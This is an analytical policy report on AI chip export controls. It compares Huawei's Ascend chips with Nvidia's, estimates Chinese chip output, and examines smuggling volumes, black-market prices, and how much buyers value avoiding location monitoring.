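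Some published comparisons understate the performance of Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at twice the speed shown here because it uses Nvidia's "sparse" figure, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. The 960DT would be half as fast as an H200 by that measure, but the two are about equal without that assumption, and the 960DT has twice the bandwidth.

McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's. Epoch AI puts the gap at nearly seven times, based on 4-bit arithmetic and the newer Ascend 950, which is slower on paper than the 910C. Both expected the gap to reach about 17 times in 2027. That matches the chips' 4-bit speeds, which are 35 petaflops (35,000 trillion operations a second) for Rubin and two for the 950. But in September 2026 Huawei brought the 960DT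 forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. The 960DT should reach four petaflops, which would narrow the gap to about nine times if Huawei delivers it on schedule and in quantity.

Huawei's lower prices used to make up for its chips' weaker performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the older Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's performance at a third of its price. At $20,000, the 950DT would match the B300 in bandwidth per dollar but offer only about 30% as much processing per dollar. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. If $20,000 was close to the old price, the new one is about $32,000, and the B300 now offers 60% more bandwidth per dollar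 in addition to its lead in processing.

### What a bigger cluster can recover

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Matching the raw speed of a rack of 72 B300s takes about 360 Ascend 950s. But the chips have to exchange results constantly, and each one sits idle while it waits for data.

All the chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with each other simultaneously at a full 0.9 terabytes a second each. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 0.1 terabytes a second. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips at 0.4 terabytes a second each. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips, but messages between distant chips pass through several layers of shared switches, where congestion can delay them.

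This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and run, and the messages between chips are short. The cluster design works less well for jobs that constantly send large amounts of data across all the chips. *Huawei fordert Nvidia mit neuen KI-Chips heraus* (Pan, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that up to a million chips could work as one system, but Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well its large systems perform.

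The extra chips also use a lot of electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that CloudMatrix delivers roughly 300 petaflops and draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system. Nvidia's system delivers about 180 petaflops, so Huawei's needs more than twice as much power for the same work, or about one extra kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At the electricity price used earlier, that costs $3,500 over five years, more than three times the $1,000 inducement. The extra power use would probably matter to a data centre operator in Singapore, where electricity and land are scarce, but it might not matter to a Gulf state with cheap power.

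### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. McGuire collected the early ones, including an assertion by the US Commerce Department and a calculation by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. The figures below are for Huawei, except the Commerce Department's, which covers all Chinese AI chips.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | – | Official assertion, June 2025 |
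| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | – | Memory available to finish chips |
| McGuire, central case | 400,000 | 1 million | Top of the public estimates, then assumed growth |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | Double the central case |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Each source of memory, added up |
| IDC | Over 300,000 in six months | 572,000 in six months | Shipments within China |

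The low estimates for 2025 now look wrong. Huawei shipped more chips in the first half of that year than the Commerce Department estimated for the full year, although some may have come from stock. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 looks possible but hard to reach. If nearly all the chips stay in China, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to meet it, over 60% more than in the first.

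Even the higher estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to run out in 2026. Only 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips would use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 would be 950PRs, which use a slower type of memory, and most of the rest would depend on the stockpile and smuggling. The smuggling estimate is little better than a guess because it assumes that unusually high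 revenue at two distributors came from illegal sales.

China also struggles to make the processors. Export controls keep the best chipmaking machines from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, so SMIC's transistors are about half as densely packed as those in Nvidia's newest chips. A larger processor would fit more transistors, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei instead shrank the two pieces in each chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. At a defect rate that Epoch AI uses as an illustration, this would raise the share of pieces that work from about 18% to 35%, and each wafer would yield more than three times as many working pieces.

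Epoch AI expects that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as it could get at home would raise that to 11%. The 2028 figure without smuggling is about 3% when measured by memory bandwidth instead of processing speed.

### The cost of moving software

Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. According to Bruegel's *Stack battles*, developers who leave CUDA spend time rewriting code, become less certain how fast it will run, and lose access to well-tuned libraries. Software also strongly affects performance. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the program that served the model made the same Nvidia hardware almost five times as productive. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, CANN, is much less mature. According to McGuire, DeepSeek researchers judged that Huawei's 910C performed 60%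 as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's.

The cost of switching per chip is lower for larger buyers. If 20 engineers at $250,000 each need a year to adapt a company's code, that adds $5,000 per chip for a buyer of 1,000 chips but only $50 for a buyer of 100,000. A neocloud has a further problem because its tenants would have to adapt their own code. A government that wants to run a few well-known open models could use versions that others have already adapted. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that more than ten domestic chipmakers supported a SenseTime model on the day of its release in November 2026. The model was small, with 9 billion parameters judging by its name. The article also quotes a Chinese government research academy's view that moving models between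 chips remains costly.

Chinese chips are much better established for running finished models than for training them. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

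Chinese developers may be becoming less dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software. In November 2026 Alibaba said it was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, according to 24 Chasa's *„Алибаба“ обучава новия си ИИ модел Qwen с разработени от компанията чипове*. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027. DeepSeek has also published tools for the Ascend 950 that other developers can reuse, as Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) describes. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that CUDA no longer ties developers to Nvidia, but Alibaba's announcement that training has begun is much weaker evidence.

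### Who can buy a Chinese chip abroad

Few buyers outside China can get Huawei's accelerators in quantity. In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company couldn't meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad. It supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong, but he didn't name them.

Malaysia may be one of the first large customers. That month it was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth RM2 billion (US$494 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. The newspaper said this would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reported that Malaysia had not announced a supplier.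 Huawei was also bidding to build a data centre for Egypt, which prompted the Trump administration to prepare a counterbid. In June, Huawei was considering deploying its Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

Huawei's chip shortage does not rule out deals like Malaysia's. If the deal's whole budget went on chips at $25,000 each, it would buy fewer than 20,000, or about 1.3% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Beijing might be willing to give up that share to gain a well-known foreign customer.

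Huawei faces a harder market in the Gulf. No large sale of Ascend chips there appears to be public, and Washington has approved large sales of American chips to the region. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 GB300s Washington planned to sell the UAE had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025. If Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, as Epoch AI estimates, the GB300s would equal closer to a quarter of its output, which is still more than Huawei could easily spare.

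The 2025 US warning about Ascend chips covered the 910C, which Malaysia is considering. The legal risk is real, because a teardown found TSMC-made processors in the 910C, and Huawei had used another company to buy TSMC wafers in breach of US rules. A neocloud that also depends on Nvidia would have a lot to lose by ignoring the warning, more than a ministry that wants a computer for national data. Washington might also hesitate to punish a friendly government.

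### Do conditions drive buyers to Huawei?

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tracking features could make American chips look like instruments of US policy and push customers towards suppliers they consider neutral. It compares the chips to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered partly over fears that the US could control it through its software. Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly argues that export bans hand China's $50 billion AI chip market to Huawei.

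McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind and so is no reason to loosen controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* goes further and argues that location checks would help American companies compete, because BIS could then approve more exports without causing more smuggling. This argument depends on BIS approving more exports, which the revised House draft of the Act did not require. The paper still cites 200,000 chips as Huawei's yearly capacity, which IDC's figures have made out of date, but its argument doesn't depend on that number.

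The F-35 comparison leaves out supply. A European air force can buy a good European fighter instead, but none of the countries CSIS names as likely to benefit (France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel) makes an accelerator that could replace Nvidia's in large numbers. CSIS is more convincing on how to address distrust. It recommends voluntary verification, with easier access for companies that accept it, which is close to what supporters of conditional licensing want.

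The Chinese market shows that restrictions can help a rival. Nvidia's chip shipments there fell by 44% in the first half of 2026, to 678,000, while Huawei's rose. But US rules kept Nvidia's best chips out, and Beijing required companies to seek approval even for the ones the US allowed, so the figures don't show how buyers would respond to a location check.

Nvidia's new tracking requirement for neoclouds outside the United States could provide better evidence. A researcher could compare how many Huawei Ascend chips those neoclouds order before and after it takes effect, and do the same for American companies' data centres in the same countries. The result would be hard to interpret because BIS imposed new licence requirements and Nvidia halted some shipments at about the same time. The most useful cases would be neoclouds that could get a governed chip promptly and still chose Huawei. If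 there are many, CSIS's concern is justified. If buyers turn to Huawei only when they can't get American chips, the problem is restricted supply, and tracking that leads to faster approvals could help.

Researchers would also need to know how much work Chinese chips do per dollar when running buyers' own models, counting the cost of electricity and engineers' time, and how long foreign customers wait for delivery. Announced deals and peak speeds are weak evidence of either.

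### How far the lead would have to shrink

The earlier model gives a rough idea of how far the lead must shrink before buyers switch. Suppose a B300 costs $40,000 and does $50,000 worth of work over its life, while an Ascend costs $20,000. Ignoring compliance costs, inducements and legal risk, a buyer who doesn't mind monitoring switches once the Ascend does 60% as much work as the B300. A buyer who would pay $5,000 to avoid monitoring switches at 50%. If the Ascend costs $32,000, the thresholds rise to 84% and 74%, so Huawei's chip shortage protects American leverage by keeping Ascend prices high.

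The 950DT has only 20% of a B300's processing speed. Huawei would have to improve about 25% a year faster than Nvidia to reach 60% of the speed of Nvidia's best chip in five years, or 44% a year faster to get there in three. Its published plans are slower than that. The 960DT would have about 11% of Rubin's speed in 2027, and the Ascend 970 about 20% in 2028, when Nvidia expects to release a newer generation.

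The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller. Huawei's 950DT already has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, and the 960DT would have 44% of Rubin's. A delay at Nvidia or a price cut at Huawei might therefore be enough to persuade a buyer that mainly runs trained models to choose Huawei, provided the software works well.

Huawei would still need enough chips to sell. Aolani, the Singapore cloud company, planned to have more than 48,000 GPUs. If they were all as fast as B300s, replacing them would take about 240,000 Ascend 950s, a sixth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The United States is therefore likely to lose leverage over governments that want a modest number of chips to run existing models long before it loses leverage over neoclouds whose customers train new ones.

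## What buyers have accepted, refused and paid

Some buyers have already faced choices like those in the model. Chinese companies stopped buying one American chip after their government warned that the chip could track them, Gulf states accepted heavy conditions to get supply, and sellers in Shenzhen have asked for several times the American price. But monitoring was rarely the only possible explanation.

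### China and the H20

Chinese companies bought large numbers of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for their market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts imports at almost $18 billion between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when a new US licence requirement blocked sales. Washington lifted the block in July. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, the H20 was popular because it ran Nvidia's CUDA software and outperformed most chips that China could make in volume.

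On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chip. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator also claimed that unnamed American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, Fortune (2025) reported.

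Beijing also urged companies to avoid the H20, according to Thubron in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, whereas China had imported an average of more than $3 billion worth a quarter before the licence requirement.

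Beijing strongly refused the H20, but Chinese companies had been buying it heavily, with little sign that fear of tracking had put them off. The H20 was not a governed chip, since nobody was using it to verify its location. Beijing objected to what the chip might do, so the episode is weak evidence of how a Chinese buyer would respond to a limited check that it could inspect.

Industrial policy could explain the refusal as well as fear does. The *Financial Times* reported that officials had judged China's own chips comparable to the Nvidia chips that American rules allowed. Every H20 that a company didn't buy was a potential sale for Huawei. Beijing was also less strict about other Nvidia hardware. Chinese law does not prohibit selling chips that the United States bars from export, according to Epoch AI, and Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted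 Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the authorities often ignore smuggled imports. A smuggled chip is no safer from remote shutdown than a legal one of the same model, so a government worried mainly about shutdown would have reason to stop both.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found that the Chinese military was still acquiring A100s, H100s and similar chips years after the controls began. According to Tom's Hardware, an Nvidia spokesman replied that the quantities were tiny next to the 100,000 or more chips in an advanced AI system. That is a fair point about military capability, but even small purchases suggest that some very security-conscious buyers thought the chips were safe enough to use. They may have kept the chips on networks with no outside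 connection, where a remote command could not reach them. Beijing's fear of such commands could therefore be genuine for large commercial data centres, where it also helps Huawei.

### The H200: licences and deliveries

After Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing made exceptions to its own restrictions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in January 2026. The table shows figures from Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X, from application to delivery.

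| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Exporters sought licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Commerce approved, same period | 879,000 |
| Delivered by May 2026 | None, according to Reuters |
| Delivered by July 2026 | "Very few", according to a Commerce official |

By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. According to The Insider's *WP*, almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, which leaves about 300,000 for AMD. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000.

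In 2021 the Commerce Department said that exporters use about half of all licences, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. At that rate, about 440,000 of these chips would eventually have reached China. Ordinary cancellations are therefore unlikely to explain why so few did.

The American and Chinese governments both seem to have limited H200 sales to China. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) attributes the shortfall to American conditions that made shipments hard to approve and to Beijing's reluctance to buy while China's own chip industry was improving. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that Chinese customs froze even legally approved chips. The US rule of January 2026 didn't require H200s to report their location,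 so a tracking condition can't explain the shortfall, though Beijing's general suspicion of the chips may have contributed. The size of the applications suggests that Chinese companies still wanted the chips, even if some requests were speculative.

By December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had started moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). They may have done this to please Beijing or to avoid American tracking, but a year of failed deliveries would be enough to explain the move.

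Chinese companies were also using American chips abroad. Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) cites one industry source's estimate that their overseas subsidiaries received hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips in the year before BIS objected in May 2026. Nvidia said it could not have shipped such chips, because Commerce had separately told it to get licences. American officials can inspect a chip in Malaysia more easily than one in Shenzhen. If the estimate is right, Chinese companies accepted easier inspection to get better chips, though they had few other ways to get them.

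### Conditions in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia accepted much more oversight. Under a May 2025 framework, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, most of them for American companies' data centres there. In return, it promised to align its rules against diversion with Washington's and to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. When Commerce approved 35,000 Blackwell chips for the region in November 2025, it required the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to meet strict security and reporting requirements. A congressional letter quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* valued these sales at about $1 billion.

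Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* says the UAE's licences require it to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spends on AI at home. It argues that similar terms would make chips twice as expensive for other countries. This overstates the cost, because the investor gets an American asset that earns money. If the UAE buys 35,000 chips for $1 billion and invests another $1 billion in the United States at a return two percentage points a year lower than it could get elsewhere, it forgoes $20 million a year, or about $2,900 per chip over five years. The buyer bears this cost, which is nearly three times the $1,000 inducement in the earlier examples.

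The Gulf agreements are the best evidence that some buyers will accept heavy oversight in return for a large supply of chips. Both governments accepted inspection, which a state might have refused because it looks like submission, and the UAE also gave up Huawei equipment.

Both countries probably had other reasons too. They rely on the United States for defence and have large funds that invest abroad anyway, and Huawei could not have supplied chips on this scale. The detailed reporting duties are unpublished, so it is unclear how intrusive they are or whether anyone checks individual chips. American companies will run much of the UAE's capacity and bear part of the burden.

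### Southeast Asia's response

Southeast Asian buyers had less room to negotiate. After the November 2026 rule required licences for most of them, Malaysia's second finance minister said, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government also promised to tell data centres not to host companies that Washington had blacklisted. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister offered to help American officials inspect companies there. Singapore accounts for 22% of Nvidia's recorded revenue, but only about 1% of the chips stay there, so inspections would do Singapore little harm. Malaysia has more to lose. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that the restrictions would cut the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case.

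Many operators are still waiting to see how the rule works. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes an adviser to AI companies who expects months of delay for new projects, because lenders hold back when they don't know when the chips will arrive. Complying also has legal risks, since China has warned companies that enforcing American restrictions on Huawei chips could break Chinese sanctions law (Okun and Viterale, *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*). Shares in two Malaysian companies that depend on data-centre construction fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Investors probably feared losing chips and Chinese customers, not the inconvenience of monitoring.

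These reactions came within weeks of the rule and under the threat of losing supply, so they are weak evidence that buyers accept oversight willingly. Two months earlier, Malaysia had been leaning towards Huawei for its national AI project. Better evidence should come after mid-February 2027, when data centres with large Chinese customers will need a licence. Their owners will have to apply, drop those customers or risk losing access to American chips. It would also help to know how many neoclouds have given up Nvidia partner status rather than enrol in Fleet Intelligence.

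### How many chips smugglers have moved

Counts of smuggled chips range from a few dozen to more than a million, depending on whether they include only documented cases. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement contracts, Asian trade records and company registers, and found that:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026;
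- traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025;
- Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners are unclear, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) includes a state telecommunications institute's order for four A100s and notes that buyers often hid chips inside large orders for other equipment. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

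C4ADS shows that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of hardware into Southeast Asia, but not that the hardware went on to China, as Tom's Hardware says. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's report that Nvidia had found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 GPUs Megaspeed imported, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Jensen Huang later said Nvidia had "counted every one". Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* describes internal contracts involving an Alibaba subsidiary, but these don't show that the hardware reached China.

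CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from many simulations of two smuggling routes, each run with different assumptions. In one route, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large quantities and divert some of the chips. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but these claims are unreliable.

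Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods:

1. Add up the chips in public allegations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Discount them for false or exaggerated claims, then scale up for smuggling that nobody detected. This gives a median of 530,000.
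2. Multiply the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then add chips that bypass those sellers. This gives a median of 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty in the first method comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. The same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a similar total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

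Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, although customs agencies often classify or value the same goods differently.

### Prices for smuggled chips

In June 2023 two Shenzhen vendors offered A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to The Japan Times' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). Markups on the newest hardware have since grown much larger. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China* reported in April 2026 that a smuggling crackdown and strong demand had nearly doubled the price of a server with eight B300s. By November sellers were asking $3 million or more, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell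 B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

Estimates of a B300 server's American price range from $400,000 to $600,000, so the table uses $550,000 throughout.

| Date | Product | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | 2 | The Japan Times |
| 2024 | Order of about 2,000 H100-class chips | $103 million | 2.1 | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | $590,000 | 1.1 | Thubron |
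| April 2026 | B300 server | $1 million | 1.8 | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | B300 server | $1.1 million | 2 | Thubron |
| September 2026 | B300 server | $2 million | 3.6 | The Insider |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $3–3.4 million | 5.5–6.2 | Ferreira |

Old chips became more expensive too. Tom's Hardware reports that by mid-2026 the price of a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020, had roughly tripled to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000).

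The November figures are asking prices, and it is unclear how many buyers paid them. They come from *Washington Post* reporters who could not confirm that the servers existed, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. One trader told the reporters that demand would be very low above a certain price. A week later, resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers were sold out.

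Rental prices also make $3 million look high. In April The Standard reported B300 rents in China of up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $27,000. If that rent covered a whole server, each chip rented for less than $5 an hour. Someone who bought a server for 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in November and rented it out at that rate would need almost nine years to recover the price, even before paying for electricity. Rents would have to be several times higher for the purchase to make sense as an investment.

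Nvidia's chips were once cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, according to a September 2024 *Financial Times* report cited by CNAS. But 方 reports that B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% in the second half of November 2026, after Washington restricted rentals abroad. In the United States, where chips were easier to get, rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November.

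### What the premium measures

The premium for a smuggled chip mostly reflects the value of having the chip at all. In April 2026, each B300 in a smuggled server cost about $125,000, compared with $69,000 in the United States. A Chinese laboratory could not legally buy a B300 in China at the American price, with or without monitoring, so one that paid the extra $56,000 would have paid it regardless of its views on monitoring.

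Suppose the US government offered the laboratory a B300 for $69,000 with a location check. Ignoring legal risk and repairs, the laboratory would stay with the smuggler only if avoiding the check was worth more than $56,000 to it. The number of buyers who stayed with smugglers would therefore be evidence of how much buyers disliked monitoring. Smugglers would also lower their prices as other customers left, so the premium before the offer would be a poor guide to the premium afterwards.

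Smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months while Washington was blocking H20 sales to China, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch AI cites. When Washington lifted the block in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall. Some customers had evidently turned to smugglers because they had no legal supply. But the legal H20 had no location check, so this doesn't show whether a check would have put those customers off.

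The premium can also change for reasons other than buyers' preferences. The smuggling crackdown and the Chinese customs freeze reduced supply, which would have raised prices even if nobody had become more worried about monitoring. Part of the premium pays for the smugglers' shell companies and compensates them for the risk of arrest.

Some of what Chinese companies paid for smuggled chips may reflect a wish for privacy or control. Until November 2026 they could apparently rent the same chips abroad lawfully, so those that bought smuggled ones probably had a reason to want the chips in China. They may have wanted to hide their work from a foreign operator or avoid losing access, but Chinese rules on sending data abroad could also explain the choice. To measure how much buyers value avoiding monitoring, researchers would need prices from a market that offers the same chip with and without it,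 and no such prices appear to be public. Nvidia's new terms for foreign neoclouds could create such a market if resellers start charging more for chips outside Fleet Intelligence.

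## Estimating whether inducements can outweigh unmonitored compute

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of the value of unmonitored compute. The available evidence comes from related choices, such as paying extra to keep data under European control. It suggests that most commercial buyers would give up at most a few thousand dollars per chip to avoid a location check, but it is of little use for estimating what governments or smugglers would give up.

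### Prices, surveys and sovereign clouds

Smuggling premiums mostly measure scarcity. Rents inside China are slightly more useful, because until November 2026 a Chinese company could apparently rent an H100 either at home, beyond the reach of American inspectors, or abroad. If Chinese companies valued privacy from those inspectors highly, rents should have been higher at home than abroad. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported an October quote of 14.58 yuan per chip-hour, or about $2.08 at seven yuan to the dollar. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of actual neocloud rentals was at $2.74 that month. The Chinese quote was for a five-year contract, but a one-year lease there cost only about 4% more.

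This comparison is too rough to rule out a premium of a few per cent. In the same week, the median advertised H100 rent was $3.53, 29% above the index of actual rentals.

Surveys can ask about monitoring directly, but people often say they will pay for things they don't end up buying. GSMA Intelligence's *Tech sovereignty moves up the agenda* reports that companies said they would pay an average of 13% more for "sovereign tech". GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, whose members hope to sell such services, and only subscribers can see the survey's details. heise online's *Data protection trumps price* reports that 65% of cloud users ranked European servers and data protection above a low price, up from 52% in 2019, but only 39% preferred to use EU services exclusively.

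Even fewer companies have acted on their concerns about sovereignty. ITPro's *Two thirds of UK enterprises want to ditch US cloud providers* reports that 66% of British companies could leave American clouds over these concerns, but only 15% had moved to a domestic provider. Civo, which ran the survey, sells a rival cloud. BARC's *Data Sovereignty 2026* (2026), a survey hosted by a software vendor, found that 40% of respondents had invested nothing in sovereignty and only 10% had a dedicated budget.

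Discrete-choice surveys reduce this problem by asking people to choose between packages that differ in price and features. Researchers then use the choices to calculate how much people value each feature. Prince and Wallsten (2025) used this method in seven countries for *Do people around the world care where their data are stored?* and found only modest evidence that people value keeping their data in their own country. They surveyed individuals, who have less to lose than a pharmaceutical company, but the method would also work with data-centre managers.

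The best price evidence comes from sovereign clouds, which keep data and operations under local control. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, separate from its other clouds and staffed by EU residents. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* (Patience, 2026) reports Amazon's estimate that the sovereign cloud costs 10–15% more than its ordinary Frankfurt region. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026), by the cloud consultancy tecRacer, compared six services and found a 15% premium on each.

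The website European Cloud found the sovereign version slightly cheaper for three services, probably because it compared euro and dollar prices without converting them. Amazon lists sovereign prices in euros and Frankfurt prices in dollars, and tecRacer's euro figures are about 1% lower than its dollar figures before conversion.

A premium of 10–15% on a $40,000 B300 would be $4,000 to $6,000. Customers who pay it value sovereignty at least that much. Besides freedom from a location check, sovereign clouds restrict who can reach the customer's data, so most customers would presumably pay less to avoid the check alone. But the premium may understate how much the most suspicious customers would pay, because Amazon, as an American company, is still subject to American law.

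Total spending on sovereign cloud is a poor guide to customers' preferences because many of them have little choice. Gartner (2026) forecast spending of $80 billion on sovereign cloud infrastructure in 2026, $47 billion of it in China, with governments as the main buyers. In BARC's survey, 61% of respondents named legal requirements as a reason for their interest. Amazon's sovereign cloud had no GPUs at launch, so its prices don't show what customers would pay for a sovereign accelerator. There also seems to be no published price premium for confidential computing on AI chips.

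### The cost of compliance

Engineering estimates cover the cost of building and running the checks, but mostly leave out the buyer's staff costs and lost business. The landmark servers cost very little per chip, but a buyer also needs people to keep records and answer questions. Avellar and Grunewald note that data centres with validated status already have to maintain inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

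Suppose the paperwork takes four people at $150,000 a year each, or $3 million over five years. That is $3,000 per chip for a buyer of 1,000 chips, $300 for a buyer of 10,000 and $30 for a buyer of 100,000. Small neoclouds would therefore benefit most from simpler paperwork.

### What a month of delay costs

Faster licensing could be a valuable inducement because waits have grown. Export licences for all kinds of goods took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies in the first half of 2025.

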